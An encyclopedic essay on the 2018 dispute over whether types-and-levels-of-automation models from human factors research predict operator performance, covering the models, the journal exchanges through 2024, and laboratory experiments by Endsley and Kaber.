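# The 2018 dispute over whether types-and-levels-of-automation models predict human performance

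## What types-and-levels models are and what the 2018 exchange asked of them

Types-and-levels-of-automation models describe how people and machines share a task. They belong to human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and how to design equipment to suit them. The models classify an automated system by its level and its type. The level, ranked from fully manual to fully automatic, is how much of the task the machine does and how much authority it has. The type, or stage, is the step of the work that the machine takes over, such as gathering information or choosing what to do. Many researchers also use the models to predict how well people will perform with a given design, both while the automation works and after it fails.

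In March 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted a special issue to these models. David Kaber, an engineer then at North Carolina State University, opened it with an article that criticized the models but proposed refining them. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, replied that the models predict performance poorly in complex work and that the field should at least consider abandoning them. Christopher Wickens and Mica Endsley, who had each helped build such models, defended them. The argument continued in journals until at least 2024.

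### Ten levels and four stages

Early work on the division of labour between people and machines treated it as a choice between two options. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people, and engineers could use the lists to assign each task to one or the other. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) described options in between in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles that search for, recover and manipulate objects. The report included a table of ten ways in which an operator and a computer could share a decision.

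Later authors usually reproduce a condensed version. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 up, the computer acts without waiting for the person. At level 7 it always reports what it did, at level 8 it reports only if asked, and at level 9 only if its own rules call for it. At level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person.

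The ten levels deal almost entirely with choosing an action and carrying it out. They are of little use for describing how a machine helps someone notice or understand a problem. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore distinguished four stages that follow the steps a person takes in handling information: acquiring it, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing that action.

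A hospital patient's treatment can involve all four types of automation. A monitor draws a nurse's attention to abnormal symptoms, which is information acquisition. A program combines the symptoms into a diagnosis, which is information analysis. The program recommends a treatment, which is action selection, and an infusion pump delivers the drug, which is action implementation. Each type can operate at a low or high level. The program might list five possible diagnoses or give only one, and the pump might wait for a nurse to press a button or start by itself.

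The levels at different stages are also largely independent. A hospital could leave the diagnosis entirely to the program and have a doctor choose the treatment unaided, or the reverse. A full description of a system in this model therefore lists four levels, one for each stage.

### Degree of automation and the four predictions

Profiles are hard to compare, so researchers who study how more automation affects people use a combined ranking called the degree of automation. All else equal, a higher level counts as more automation. So does a later stage, partly because systems that automate a late stage have usually automated the earlier ones too. A system with both higher levels and more automated stages ranks higher still. For example, a monitor that only raises alerts ranks below the same monitor with a diagnosis program, which ranks below a version that also gives treatment advice.

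The rules don't determine which of two systems is more automated when one has the higher level and the other has the later stage. Suppose a program in one hospital makes the diagnosis by itself and leaves the choice of treatment to a doctor, while in another hospital a doctor makes the diagnosis unaided and a program then only lists possible treatments. The first program works at the higher level and the second at the later stage, and nobody can rank them without a common numerical scale for stages and levels. The researchers who set out the rules doubted that anyone could construct one. Degree of automation is therefore an ordinal measure. Like finishing places in a race, it gives an order without the distances between places, so forecasts based on it can give the direction of an effect but not its size.

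Four such forecasts make up the routine-failure trade-off, which Wickens nicknamed the lumberjack effect, after the idea that a taller tree has farther to fall. One forecast concerns workload, the effort that a task demands of the person doing it. Another concerns situation awareness, which, in the usage that Endsley established in the 1980s, is a person's grasp of what is happening in a system, what it means and what will happen next.

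| Outcome | Forecast as degree of automation rises | A common way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance (automation working) | Improves | Speed or accuracy of person and machine together |
| Workload | Falls | A questionnaire, or performance on a simultaneous second task |
| Situation awareness | Falls | Questions to the person about the current state of the system |
| Performance after a failure | Worsens | Speed or accuracy of the person working by hand |

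A causal explanation connects the four. When a machine takes over more of a person's work, workload falls almost by definition, unless the automation adds new work, such as setup and monitoring. People tend to spend the spare attention on other tasks and then lose track of the automated one. For example, a pilot on autopilot may not know the aircraft's altitude or which mode the flight computer is in. This matters little until the automation stops and someone with an out-of-date picture of the situation has to take over. Human factors researchers call the resulting slow or poor intervention the out-of-the-loop problem.

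This explanation links the forecasts. If an experiment found that situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, it would contradict one forecast directly and remove much of the reason to expect the forecast about failures to hold. Poor performance after a failure would not so clearly show that situation awareness had fallen, because people can lose skill at a task they no longer practise even if they know exactly what the system is doing.

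"Failure" can also mean several things. Hardware can break, software can contain errors, and automation can work as designed in circumstances it was not designed for. Experimenters have often studied the simplest case, in which the automation stops altogether and the person resumes the task by hand. They then measure return-to-manual performance. A separate dispute later arose over whether this case can represent the failures that professionals meet at work.

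### Classifying, predicting and prescribing

People use these models to classify a design with a label engineers can agree on, to predict from that label how people will perform, and to prescribe which level and stage a designer should choose. A model can do one of these jobs well and another badly.

The levels of driving automation published by the standards body SAE International, which Kaber used as his example in 2018, show how a classification can succeed even if a prediction based on it fails. The levels run from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road, and at Level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions while the driver stands ready to take over on request. A manufacturer might build one car in Level 2 and Level 3 versions, with the same controls and displays, and engineers might agree at once on both labels. If drivers of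 the two versions then recovered equally well when the automation dropped out, the classification would have succeeded completely, but the prediction that drivers do worse after a failure at the higher level would have been wrong.

A different comparison would be less damaging to the models. If one Level 3 car gave a chime four seconds ahead and another gave a clear display ten seconds ahead, their drivers would probably differ in how well they took over, and the level alone could not explain the difference. But the models' forecasts apply only when all else is equal, and the warnings here differ, so a defender could accept the result without revising the models. A fair test changes only the degree of automation. This is much easier to arrange with a simple laboratory task than in a cockpit or a power station, where a change in the automation usually changes the displays and procedures too.

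Prescribing what to automate is the most demanding use of a model. Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Their primary criterion was automation's effects on human performance, and their secondary criteria included the automation's reliability and the consequences of wrong actions. Such advice can be no better than the forecasts of human performance it relies on, so the dispute over predictive validity, or how well a model's forecasts match later observations, matters to people who design equipment.

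Even a correct forecast may not tell a designer which design to choose. Suppose a more automated design brings an extra benefit *B* each time it works and an extra loss *C* each time it fails, and that it fails with probability *p*. It is the better choice on average if (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pC*. If it fails once in a thousand uses, the less automated design is better only when *C* is more than 999 times *B*. *C* may well be that large in a nuclear plant or an airliner. The designer still has to estimate both *B* and *C*, because a ranking doesn't provide them.

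The best level of automation also depends on how performance after a failure changes as automation increases. If it holds steady until the degree of automation is quite high, a designer can automate up to that point without making it worse. If it declines at every step, each gain in routine performance comes with worse performance after a failure. Some researchers have favoured intermediate levels, and Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, described them as a way to keep operators involved, with better situation awareness and fewer out-of-the-loop problems. A middle level is the best choice in general only if most of the benefit comes before the middle of the range and most of the harm after it. Establishing this takes experiments that measure the size of the effects at each level.

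### The exchange and its sequels

Kaber presented many of his ideas in a seminar at the University of Toronto in December 2016. With Kaber's permission, Jamieson, who works there, shared a recording with Skraaning, his collaborator at the Institute for Energy Technology in Norway. Jamieson and Skraaning had by then spent years on simulator studies of people running complex industrial processes.

The special issue is volume 12, issue 1 of the journal, dated 1 March 2018. It opens with *Preface to the Special Issue on Advancing Models of Human–Automation Interaction* (2018), followed by Kaber's lead article, *Issues in Human–Automation Interaction Modeling*, on pages 7 to 24. Kaber (2019) summed up the article's main demand in the slides *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*: researchers need descriptive accounts of how people respond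 to each level of automation before they can build detailed frameworks for design. Kaber was criticising a tradition he had contributed to as Endsley's co-author on the 1999 paper.

Several of those who replied had equally close ties to the models. Thomas Sheridan, co-author of the 1978 scale and the 2000 model, doubted that function allocation could ever become a science, according to a summary of the issue in the trade publication EE World. Wickens (2017) argued in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, which appeared online ahead of the issue, that changes to the trade-off model could address some of Kaber's concerns. Endsley also defended the use of levels in design. John Lee, Missy Cummings and Evan Byrne contributed commentaries too, and Kaber closed the issue with a response to all the commentaries (pp. 86–93).

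Jamieson and Skraaning challenged the models' forecasts only for complex work, in which trained professionals manage many interacting systems and a mistake can endanger lives or production. They accepted that the published experiments support the forecasts for simple work, meaning tasks that a student can learn in a few hours. They asked whether anyone had shown that the forecasts hold for complex work, and whether designers of safety-critical equipment should rely on them if nobody had.

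The argument then moved to the journal *Human Factors*, where Jamieson and Skraaning published their own experiment, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). They tested the forecasts with expert operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant and its controls. The article is in the June 2020 issue, but the replies to it cite it as 2019 because its supplemental material went online on 27 July 2019. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argued in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020) that the experiment was not a proper test. Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), which the journal put online on 7 February 2020 and printed in the same issue as the experiment.

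A third round returned to the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* in December 2024 (volume 18, issue 4). This time Skraaning and Jamieson wrote the lead article, *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), on what should count as a failure when researchers test such forecasts. Fifteen commentaries followed, from specialists in fields including aviation, nuclear power and road transport. Endsley and Cummings, who had both contributed in 2018, wrote two of them. Another, *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024), proposed a classification of automation errors to complement the lead article's. Skraaning and Jamieson then published a rejoinder and a revised list of the ways automation can fail.

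## The theoretical arguments for discarding or keeping the models

In his 2018 article, Kaber conceded much of the case against the models before anyone replied. Its subtitle refers to the "presumptive aspects" of the frameworks, which divide up a task and include presumptions about how people will respond to the division. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber was concerned that individual experiments had produced inconsistent trends, and that models built on the stages of information processing might not describe what operators of complex systems do. He wanted researchers to move from artificial tasks to the problems designers face, and to consider teamwork and trust as well as information processing.

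According to EE World, Kaber also noted the conceptual criticisms that some levels should never be used, that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome, and that they do not address the right design question. For example, at level 6 of the ten-level scale, the computer acts unless the person vetoes it in time. The level specifies who acts, but not whether the computer's designer or the person who failed to veto the action should answer for a bad result.

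### Kaber's "descriptive" levels

Kaber proposed defining levels in a way that describes how people respond to them. His example was SAE Level 3, which requires the driver only to be ready to take over. According to EE World, Kaber's version gave the driver more to do, particularly in navigating, watching the road environment, and monitoring the system and intervening. A year later, Kaber explained that he wanted to make clear what each division of tasks implies for the driver's performance, workload and situation awareness, in normal and abnormal conditions. A definition written this way might include how long drivers take to regain control and how much they can report about the traffic around them.

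SAE also calls its driving levels descriptive, but in a different sense from Kaber's. A guiding principle of *J3016* (2016), the standard that defines the levels, is that it should be descriptive rather than normative, meaning that the levels impose no requirements on manufacturers. Canellas and Haga (2020) pointed out in *Unsafe At Any Level*, a critique of the use of the levels in regulation, that they also depend on what the manufacturer intends. The 2018 edition of the standard specifies that levels are "assigned, rather than measured", so a manufacturer can correctly label a car Level 3 before anyone has driven it. A level that is descriptive in Kaber's sense is wrong if it doesn't match drivers' observed behaviour.

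A designer who applies an accurate account of how people drive existing cars to a new car is making a prediction. Kaber's proposal therefore still depends on people responding similarly to different systems at the same level of automation. Several of the arguments against the models amount to reasons to expect that their responses will differ.

Kaber nevertheless wanted to keep the models. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he argued that the models are handy and that they are the best human factors researchers can offer designers, who should not lose them before a replacement exists. He also cited SAE's adoption of levels as evidence that levels are useful, and he thought the modelling of levels was still at an early stage.

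### The missing data

In 1951 Fitts and his colleagues recognized that comparing people with machines would require a research programme to measure human performance. In 1985 Harold Price reviewed the methods for dividing work between people and machines and found them generally hard to apply. In a passage that Jamieson and Skraaning quote, he explained that the methods presumed large quantities of numerical data on human performance, which designers could calibrate to a new design's conditions. Such data did not exist, he wrote, "and they probably never will". Jamieson and Skraaning think the next three decades confirmed his prediction. They would like more data too, but do not expect the field to find the resources to collect them.

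With only three levels at each of the four stages, there are 3⁴, or 81, possible profiles. To measure routine performance, workload, situation awareness and performance after a failure for each profile, researchers would need 324 averages, and these would hold for only one task, one set of displays and one kind of operator. With ten levels at each stage, there would be 10,000 profiles. The finer-grained levels Kaber calls for would increase the number of profiles.

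The argument is much less damaging to the routine-failure trade-off, which predicts only the direction of each effect. Researchers can establish a direction from a modest number of comparisons, without testing every cell in the grid.

Catherine Burns, an engineer who wrote one of the commentaries, saw the growth of massive data collection as a way around the shortage. In *Automation and the Human Factors Race to Catch Up* (2018), she agreed with Kaber but argued that the discipline was falling behind technology. According to its abstract, she called for richer models, field studies and more complex laboratory studies, and saw an opportunity for a more data-driven approach. Kaber later made a similar suggestion, that designers could project the effects of a new system from records of older ones, then use the new system's operating data to correct the levels for the next design.

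This seems plausible for cars. Manufacturers sell many similar vehicles, each model resembles the last, and drivers have to take over often enough for patterns to emerge. It seems less plausible for a nuclear control room, where designs are few and serious failures are rare. Price also said the methods required data calibrated to the new design, and even for cars, records of the old design don't meet that requirement. His "never" may be too strong for mass-produced equipment, but there is little reason to doubt it for equipment that engineers build once or a few times.

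### Whether complex systems differ in kind

Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that more data from simple tasks would help. They agree with the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that simple and complex technological systems differ in kind. The behaviour of a complex system emerges from interactions among its parts, so nobody can work it out from the parts alone. They also cite the engineer William Rouse, who in 1988 had reservations about using empirical data to deduce how people would perform in any reasonably complex system. If this is right, an experiment with students on a simplified task may not give even a rough estimate of what a control-room crew would do.

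They prefer to work inductively, building prototypes, testing them in realistic simulators, and drawing design principles from the results. This fits badly with their description of complex systems as "essentially unpredictable", because a principle drawn from one control room can help in designing another only if some regularities carry over between such systems.

A more modest version of the argument, which avoids this difficulty, is that complex work may have regularities of its own that researchers can find only by studying complex work. This seems right as a caution about method, but it does not settle whether the forecasts about degree of automation are among those regularities.

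Perrow's view of accidents also does not imply that operators' average behaviour is unpredictable. An insurer cannot foresee a particular car crash, which may depend on a chance combination of ice, a worn tyre and a distracted driver, but it can forecast that teenagers will have more crashes than their parents. Similarly, even if nobody can foresee which combination of faults will disable a plant, it could still be true that operators diagnose faults more slowly when automation has been doing their work.

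The defenders treat the question as empirical. In 2020, Wickens and colleagues granted that few of the experiments behind the trade-off involved real operators in complex settings. They said the effects there might be as strong as in the laboratory, weaker, or absent, and called for more research. Christopher Miller, another of the 2018 commentators, took a middle position. In Kaber's summary, Miller held that dividing a complex problem into discrete levels can isolate some of the causal links between automation and performance, but loses details that designers need.

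A difference in kind would explain any failure of the forecasts in complex work, but it cannot establish that they failed. As evidence of failure, Jamieson and Skraaning rely on a table of five studies, one of them their own, with professional or military participants.

### Faulty concepts or missing facts

In 1963 Nehemiah Jordan argued in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* that when a discipline stops making progress despite diligent work, the likely cause is faulty concepts, not a shortage of facts. He thought the allocation of functions between people and machines was such a case. Jamieson and Skraaning apply his argument to levels of automation. They see no systematic flaw in the experiments' methods, so they suspect the concepts and do not expect finer levels to predict performance any better than coarse ones.

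They also describe a dilemma for anyone who tries to refine the levels. Operators of a flight deck or an industrial plant can use its many automatic devices in different combinations, which a single scale cannot capture. Researchers could give each function its own scale, or let the levels change with the circumstances. But the more they do this, the closer they come to describing every system separately, which would give designers no general forecast to apply to a new system.

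This looks like the most serious objection to Kaber's proposal. His descriptive levels would become more accurate if they included more detail about a particular kind of system, such as what a Level 3 driver does about navigation, but each detail would make them harder to apply to a ship or a power station. The levels could be both accurate and widely applicable only if people responded similarly to different systems at the same level, and Kaber himself was concerned that the experiments showed inconsistent trends.

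Jordan's diagnosis is less convincing against the models as a whole, because it assumes that the field has reached a dead end. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the forecasts hold for simple work, so the concepts do organize some of the facts. A theory that works in one domain and fails in another may have faulty concepts, but it may also lack a variable that matters only in the second domain. Jamieson and Skraaning reach a milder conclusion than Jordan, that faulty concepts are as likely an explanation as insufficient facts.

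They also exaggerate how long researchers have had to test the models. They mock Kaber's talk of infancy by calling it a 65-year-old infancy, counting from the Fitts list of 1951. But that list assigned whole tasks to people or machines and had no levels. In 2018 the ten-level scale was 40 years old and the four-stage model was 18. Even 18 years is long enough to expect evidence from complex work.

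### Wickens's simpler and more elaborate model

Wickens hoped to answer Kaber with two kinds of changes to the models, simplifications and elaborations, according to the abstract of his article. In summarizing the article, Kaber wrote that the changes were needed to account for discontinuities, meaning that people's responses do not change smoothly as the level of automation rises.

In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, Wickens (2021) set out a version with both kinds of change. It reduces the four stages to two, assessing the situation and deciding what to do, and gives each a low and a high level. His example is an aid that helps pilots avoid collisions. At the assessment stage, it can display all nearby aircraft (low) or only the most threatening one (high). At the decision stage, it can offer a choice between climbing and turning left (low)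 or tell the pilot to climb (high).

Testing for the trade-off then requires only four measurements: routine performance (*R*) and performance after a failure (*F*), each at a lower and a higher degree of automation. The forecast is that *R*(high) > *R*(low) and *F*(high) < *F*(low). Both inequalities must hold for there to be a trade-off.

The elaboration adds transparency, meaning displays or training that let people see what the automation is doing and why, including the raw data it works from. Wickens gave two reasons why people might lose track of an automated task. They may remember less about actions they did not carry out themselves, or they may be unable to see what the automation is doing. The remedy for the first problem is to lower the degree of automation, which gives up some of its benefit. The remedy for the second is a better display, which should raise *F*(high) without lowering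 *R*(high), a possibility Wickens called a "free lunch". He reported an experiment with air traffic controllers in which such a display much reduced the loss of performance at the first failure. He noted that the experiment did not include a failure of the less automated design, so the full test remained to be done.

The simplification addresses Price's objection better than Kaber's proposal does, because four averages are far easier to measure than 324. It also avoids much of the trouble with combined devices, since most people could agree on whether an aid mainly informs or mainly decides. But a designer choosing between two decision aids at the same level would learn nothing from it.

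The elaboration gives more guidance but leaves less for degree of automation to explain. If transparency can remove most of the harm from a failure, someone who knows only the degree of automation cannot predict how bad the failure will be. Jamieson and Skraaning could reasonably take this as a concession, but theories normally improve this way, provided researchers specify the new variable before they run an experiment. If they bring in transparency only after an experiment fails to show the predicted harm, they explain away the result and learn little.

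### Keeping a model for want of a better one

Jamieson and Skraaning reject both of Kaber's reasons for keeping the models. They ask how handy a model can be if it predicts badly, and whether anyone should encourage its use in safety-critical design. They consider the argument that the models should be kept because there is no replacement false and harmful, because it discourages people from looking for one. In their view, critics do not need to offer anything better.

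They are right about whether the forecasts are true, because that does not depend on what else is available. But a designer has to choose something, so the alternatives matter. Suppose one of two possible designs is safer after a failure. Guessing would identify the safer design half the time, so a model that is right 60% of the time is poor but better than guessing. If the model is right only 50% of the time in control rooms, it adds nothing, and it does harm if designers trust it and skip a prototype test that would have been right 80% of the time. Kaber's defence therefore works only if the models do better than chance in the setting where designers use them, and only while designers have no better source of evidence. For complex work, the models' success rate is the point in dispute.

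Sheridan's commentary suggests that designers do have another source. He doubted that function allocation could become a science and expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of experience, art and "iterative trial and error", in the passage quoted by EE World. This is close to how Jamieson and Skraaning work. Sheridan gave the US categories for automated vehicles as a key example of levels unsuited to their context. He also wrote, as quoted by Canellas and Haga, that he had never intended levels as "a prescription for designing automation". That may be true of the 1978 scale, but it is harder to reconcile with the 2000 paper, in which he and his co-authors offered their model as an objective basis for deciding what to automate.

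Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the SAE standard, which adopted levels, is a simplified abstraction that interested parties negotiated. They add that some airlines and drilling engineers who tried to apply levels found them of little use. They note that the standard's 2016 edition leaves out automated emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both intervene in the car's speed or direction. Two cars could thus have the same level even if only one of them brakes by itself in an emergency. Adoption of the standard shows that people find the labels convenient, but it does not show that the labels predict how anyone will drive.

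### Design questions that levels leave out

Jamieson and Skraaning also argued that the models limit the questions designers think to ask. Research on levels implies one way to decide how automation should interact with people, which is to adjust the division of tasks and see how performance, situation awareness and workload change. While working on ideas for highly automated nuclear plants, they came across other kinds of questions. One was whether operators should deal with many separate automatic agents, each in charge of a component or subsystem, or with one agent that represents them all. Another was whether one crew member should communicate with the automation or everyone should hear the exchange. They found no useful guidance in the research on levels. They also warned against replacing levels with another single idea, such as trust or teamwork.

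In his commentary, as EE World quotes it, John Lee made a related suggestion about cars, that considering several perspectives may work better than fine-tuning the single perspective of "who does what". Canellas and Haga draw on Lee to observe that automating a task also creates new work for the people who manage the automation. They illustrate the problem with an imaginary team of two. Your teammate gets the instructions for an assignment. You are told only that you may have to finish it at any moment, without notice, and that any failure will be entirely your fault. A chart of who does what would show your teammate working and you standing by, but it would omit the lack of instructions, the risk of a sudden handover and the blame that make your position hopeless.

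Canellas and Haga cite Jamieson and Skraaning to support their own doubts about levels, but they accept that the out-of-the-loop problem is real. They argue that decades of research on it made crashes of partly automated cars foreseeable. Someone can therefore stop ranking systems by level and still accept the causal explanation behind the forecasts. Jamieson and Skraaning go further and doubt the forecasts for complex work.

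Endsley answers the complaint that the levels approach is too narrow by giving level a smaller role. Kaber summarized her 2018 article as holding that the approach is useful but that designers need a model that covers more factors. *From Here to Autonomy* had introduced her version of such a model, the human-autonomy system oversight model, in 2017. The model centres on what she calls the automation conundrum: as automation becomes more extensive and more reliable, the people overseeing it become less aware of critical information and less able to take over. Because reliability matters as well as level, two systems at the same level could produce different results if one fails so rarely that its operators have stopped watching it.

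Endsley (2018) laid out the other design choices in an April presentation, *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*. They include how wide a range of conditions the automation can handle, how many functions it controls, whether its level can change over time, and how finely people have to direct it, from controlling each action manually to just setting a goal. They also include how clearly the interface presents information, whether it draws attention to the automation's current mode, whether it helps people when they suddenly have to take back manual control, and whether people can understand and predict what the automation will do.

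This answers part of the complaint, because how finely people direct the automation bears on whether operators should deal with many agents or one. But nothing in the list covers how a crew should divide its communication with the automation, so at least one of Jamieson and Skraaning's questions remains open. The model also makes prediction harder. Endsley could say that raising the level of automation tends to reduce situation awareness if reliability, workload and the interface stay the same. In a real control room they would all change together, so she would need to know how strong each factor's effect is and how the effects combine to forecast what will happen.

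### The other commentaries and Kaber's later view

Most of the other commentators wanted to supplement the levels or replace them with another way of analysing work. The table summarises their positions as Kaber described them in his March 2019 slides.

| Commentator | Main concern | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Miller | Discrete levels omit details of the interaction | Shared mental models that let people and machines negotiate who does a task |
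| Burns | Levels may not keep up with the pace of development | Combine degree of automation with cognitive work analysis, which maps the demands and constraints of a job |
| Naikar | Levels record who does what and ignore who could do it, or how this changes over time | Diagrams of each agent's limits, to show where work can shift |
| Cummings | Levels are useful only for classification | A model of skills, rules and knowledge, extended to cover expertise and uncertainty |
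| Kirlik | Designers should allow for how people adapt in practice | Interfaces that exploit adaptive habits, such as settling for a good enough option |
| Johnson and colleagues | Designers need to know how people and machines depend on each other | "Co-active design", which analyses that dependence |
| Lee | Automation is not a single independent element | Network analysis of the agents and their surroundings |

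Cummings's view on using levels in design was the closest to Jamieson and Skraaning's. Evan Byrne was more hopeful about models in general. EE World quotes him as expecting a better understanding of human behaviour to strengthen them.

Kaber responded by assigning almost all the methods to phases in the life of a system, from first idea to disposal. In the concept phase, designers would use the original levels to identify feasible divisions of work and project their outcomes. They would also use Endsley's model for a broader view and Wickens's degree of automation to consider what might happen after a failure. They would use descriptive levels during detailed design. Prototype tests and operating records would follow and inform the next version. Kaber's summary omits Sheridan's commentary and the proposal to discard the models.

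The scheme makes an early mistake easier to correct, because later tests can expose a bad forecast. But it uses the forecasts in the concept phase, when designers have no prototype and would have the least evidence against a wrong forecast. None of this shows that the alternatives predict any better. Several are methods for analysing work and make no forecast comparable to the trade-off, and Kaber noted that some were still under development.

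The same slides contain an idea about driving that none of the level scales can express. Early automation handles common, minor hazards, so drivers get less practice, and their skill at handling the harder hazards left to them may decline. Kaber saw a paradox if that skill declines faster than engineers can automate the handling of those hazards, because drivers would then be less safe during the transition. This prediction needs more than a ranking, because it depends on two rates of change while the car's level stays the same. It also relies on the mechanism that the models' defenders emphasize.

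### Whether null results can count against the trade-off

In the 2024 round of the dispute, Endsley added the argument that a few studies failing to find the trade-off would refute it only if it were deterministic, meaning that more automation always led to worse performance after a failure. She takes it to be probabilistic, meaning that more automation makes out-of-the-loop problems more likely. How much more likely depends on factors such as competing tasks, time spent on the task, the transparency of the displays, and training.

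She is right that a single null result, a finding of no statistically significant difference, cannot refute a claim of this kind. How much it should count depends on the experiment's statistical power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose that 20% of people respond badly to a failure under low automation and 40% do so under high automation. An experiment with about 80 people in each group has roughly an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the usual 5% threshold, while one with ten in each group has roughly a one in six chance.

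A null result in the large experiment would occur 20% of the time if the effect were real and 95% of the time if there were no effect, so it favours "no effect" by a factor of almost five. In the small experiment, the chances are about 83% and 95%, and the factor is only 1.14. Three independent null results favour "no effect" by a factor of more than 100 if the experiments are large, and by about 1.5 if they are small. A probabilistic claim can therefore remain plausible after many null results from small experiments, but only after very few from large ones.

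Wickens and colleagues had similarly written in 2020 that researchers who claim to have shown that an effect is absent must have enough statistical power to detect it and must report that power. The demand is fair, but it applies only to people who claim that the effect is absent from complex work, not to those who say only that nobody has demonstrated it there. Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 article mostly makes the second, weaker claim, which leaves the burden of proof with the people who want designers to rely on the forecasts.

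Endsley's argument also has a weakness, because "more likely" can refer to an average over all settings or to each setting separately. Suppose that in nine of ten equally large experiments, students make 20 percentage points more errors after a failure under high automation, and in the tenth, professionals show no difference. The average increase is 18 points, so the trade-off is true on average, but it would still mislead the designer of a control room. The designer needs a claim about control rooms, and evidence from students cannot settle that claim without a reason to think that students and professionals respond alike.

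The list of other influences also makes the claim hard to test. If high automation does no harm in an experiment, a defender can suggest that the displays were unusually transparent, the participants were well trained, or there were no competing tasks. Any of these may be true, but if defenders can choose an explanation after seeing the result, no result can count against the claim. They would need to say beforehand which conditions should produce the harm and roughly how large it should be.

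An experiment that met those conditions and estimated the difference precisely could count against the trade-off. Suppose both sides agreed in advance that an increase of less than five percentage points in bad responses would be too small to matter. If the 95% confidence interval for the difference then ran from −3 to +4 points, the trade-off would have failed in that setting. With a base rate of 20% for bad responses, an interval that narrow would require about a thousand people in each group, and recruiting a thousand control-room crews is not feasible. Researchers would need far fewer if they measured response times, which carry more information than a count of successes and failures, and tested the same people under every degree of automation. But people who have seen one failure will expect the next, and the trade-off is supposed to be worst when a failure is unexpected.

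## Laboratory experiments that vary the level of automation

Most of the experimental support for the routine-failure trade-off comes from studies of students. Researchers train volunteers on a simulated task, give them different levels of automation, and compare their performance while the automation works and after it fails. If participants are assigned to groups at random, a reliable difference between the groups can be attributed to the level of automation. Endsley and Kaber ran several of the experiments that the models' defenders rely on, and the results only partly fit the four forecasts.

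### Endsley and Kaber's experiments

In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris published *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, which reported an experiment on navigation decisions. Participants worked with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions from stored rules. After the system failed, they took longer to decide, and slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people process information passively when they check a machine's decisions instead of making their own.

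Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that the slowdown was greatest among people whose system acted only with their consent. Other participants had more automated systems, which acted unless vetoed or without consulting them at all, so the slowdown did not simply increase with the level of automation.

Endsley and Kaber (1999) devised their own ten-level scale for the experiment in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. The scale divides a task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and assigns each function to the person, the computer or both. Kaber and Endsley (1997) give detailed results in an early account, *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*.

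Thirty university students had to eliminate coloured boxes that moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They earned rewards for each box they eliminated and were penalised for each one that reached the deadline at the centre. They could not eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy. Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation stopped at three random moments and the student worked by hand for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the screen three times and asked what was on it, what it meant and what would happen next.

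The table shows who did what at each level and how well students understood the state of the task. It omits monitoring, which the person and the computer shared at levels 2 through 9.

| Level | Generates options | Selects one | Implements it | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Lower |
| 2. Action support | Person | Person | Both | Lower |
| 3. Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer | Lower |
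| 4. Shared control | Both | Person | Both | Lower |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Person | Computer | Lower |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Higher |
| 7. Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer | Lower |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer | Higher |
| 9. Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer | Higher |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Higher |

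Understanding was the only part of situation awareness that differed significantly between levels. It was better at most of the higher levels, which contradicts the forecast that awareness falls as automation increases. But understanding did not rise steadily with automation. It depended on whether the student had to select options alone, and it was poor at level 7, where the computer generated the options and the student chose among them. Kaber and Endsley reasoned that students with fewer duties had more time to take in the display.

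The effect of the automation level on routine performance depended on the measure. Students dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, and with fewer when the computer also generated options. They let the most boxes reach the deadline under manual control and the fewest at levels 7 and 8. A designer who cares about the amount of work done would therefore choose a much lower level than one who cares about missed events.

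After a failure, students regained control more slowly and dealt with fewer boxes if they had been working at level 3 or level 8. Both levels involved queuing boxes in advance, and the researchers thought that looking ahead had made students less aware of the current situation. Students recovered better from levels at which they still took part in implementing each action. Because level 3 is near the bottom of the scale, these results support a prediction about one stage of automation more than one about its overall degree.

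Students at level 8 understood the task better than students at most other levels but still recovered badly after a failure. Loss of situation awareness therefore cannot be the whole reason for poor performance after a failure, at least in this task. However, the experiment was small. Thirty students had two failure trials each, which makes six trials per level if the researchers divided the 60 evenly. That is too few to rank neighbouring levels with any confidence.

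Kaber and Endsley took the results as support for intermediate levels, but they applied "intermediate" to levels as far apart as 2 and 8, which had different benefits and drawbacks. If level 2 is the best compromise, as the recovery results suggest, the experiments support automating a little of the implementation and leaving the planning to people, which is more specific than advice to use an intermediate level.

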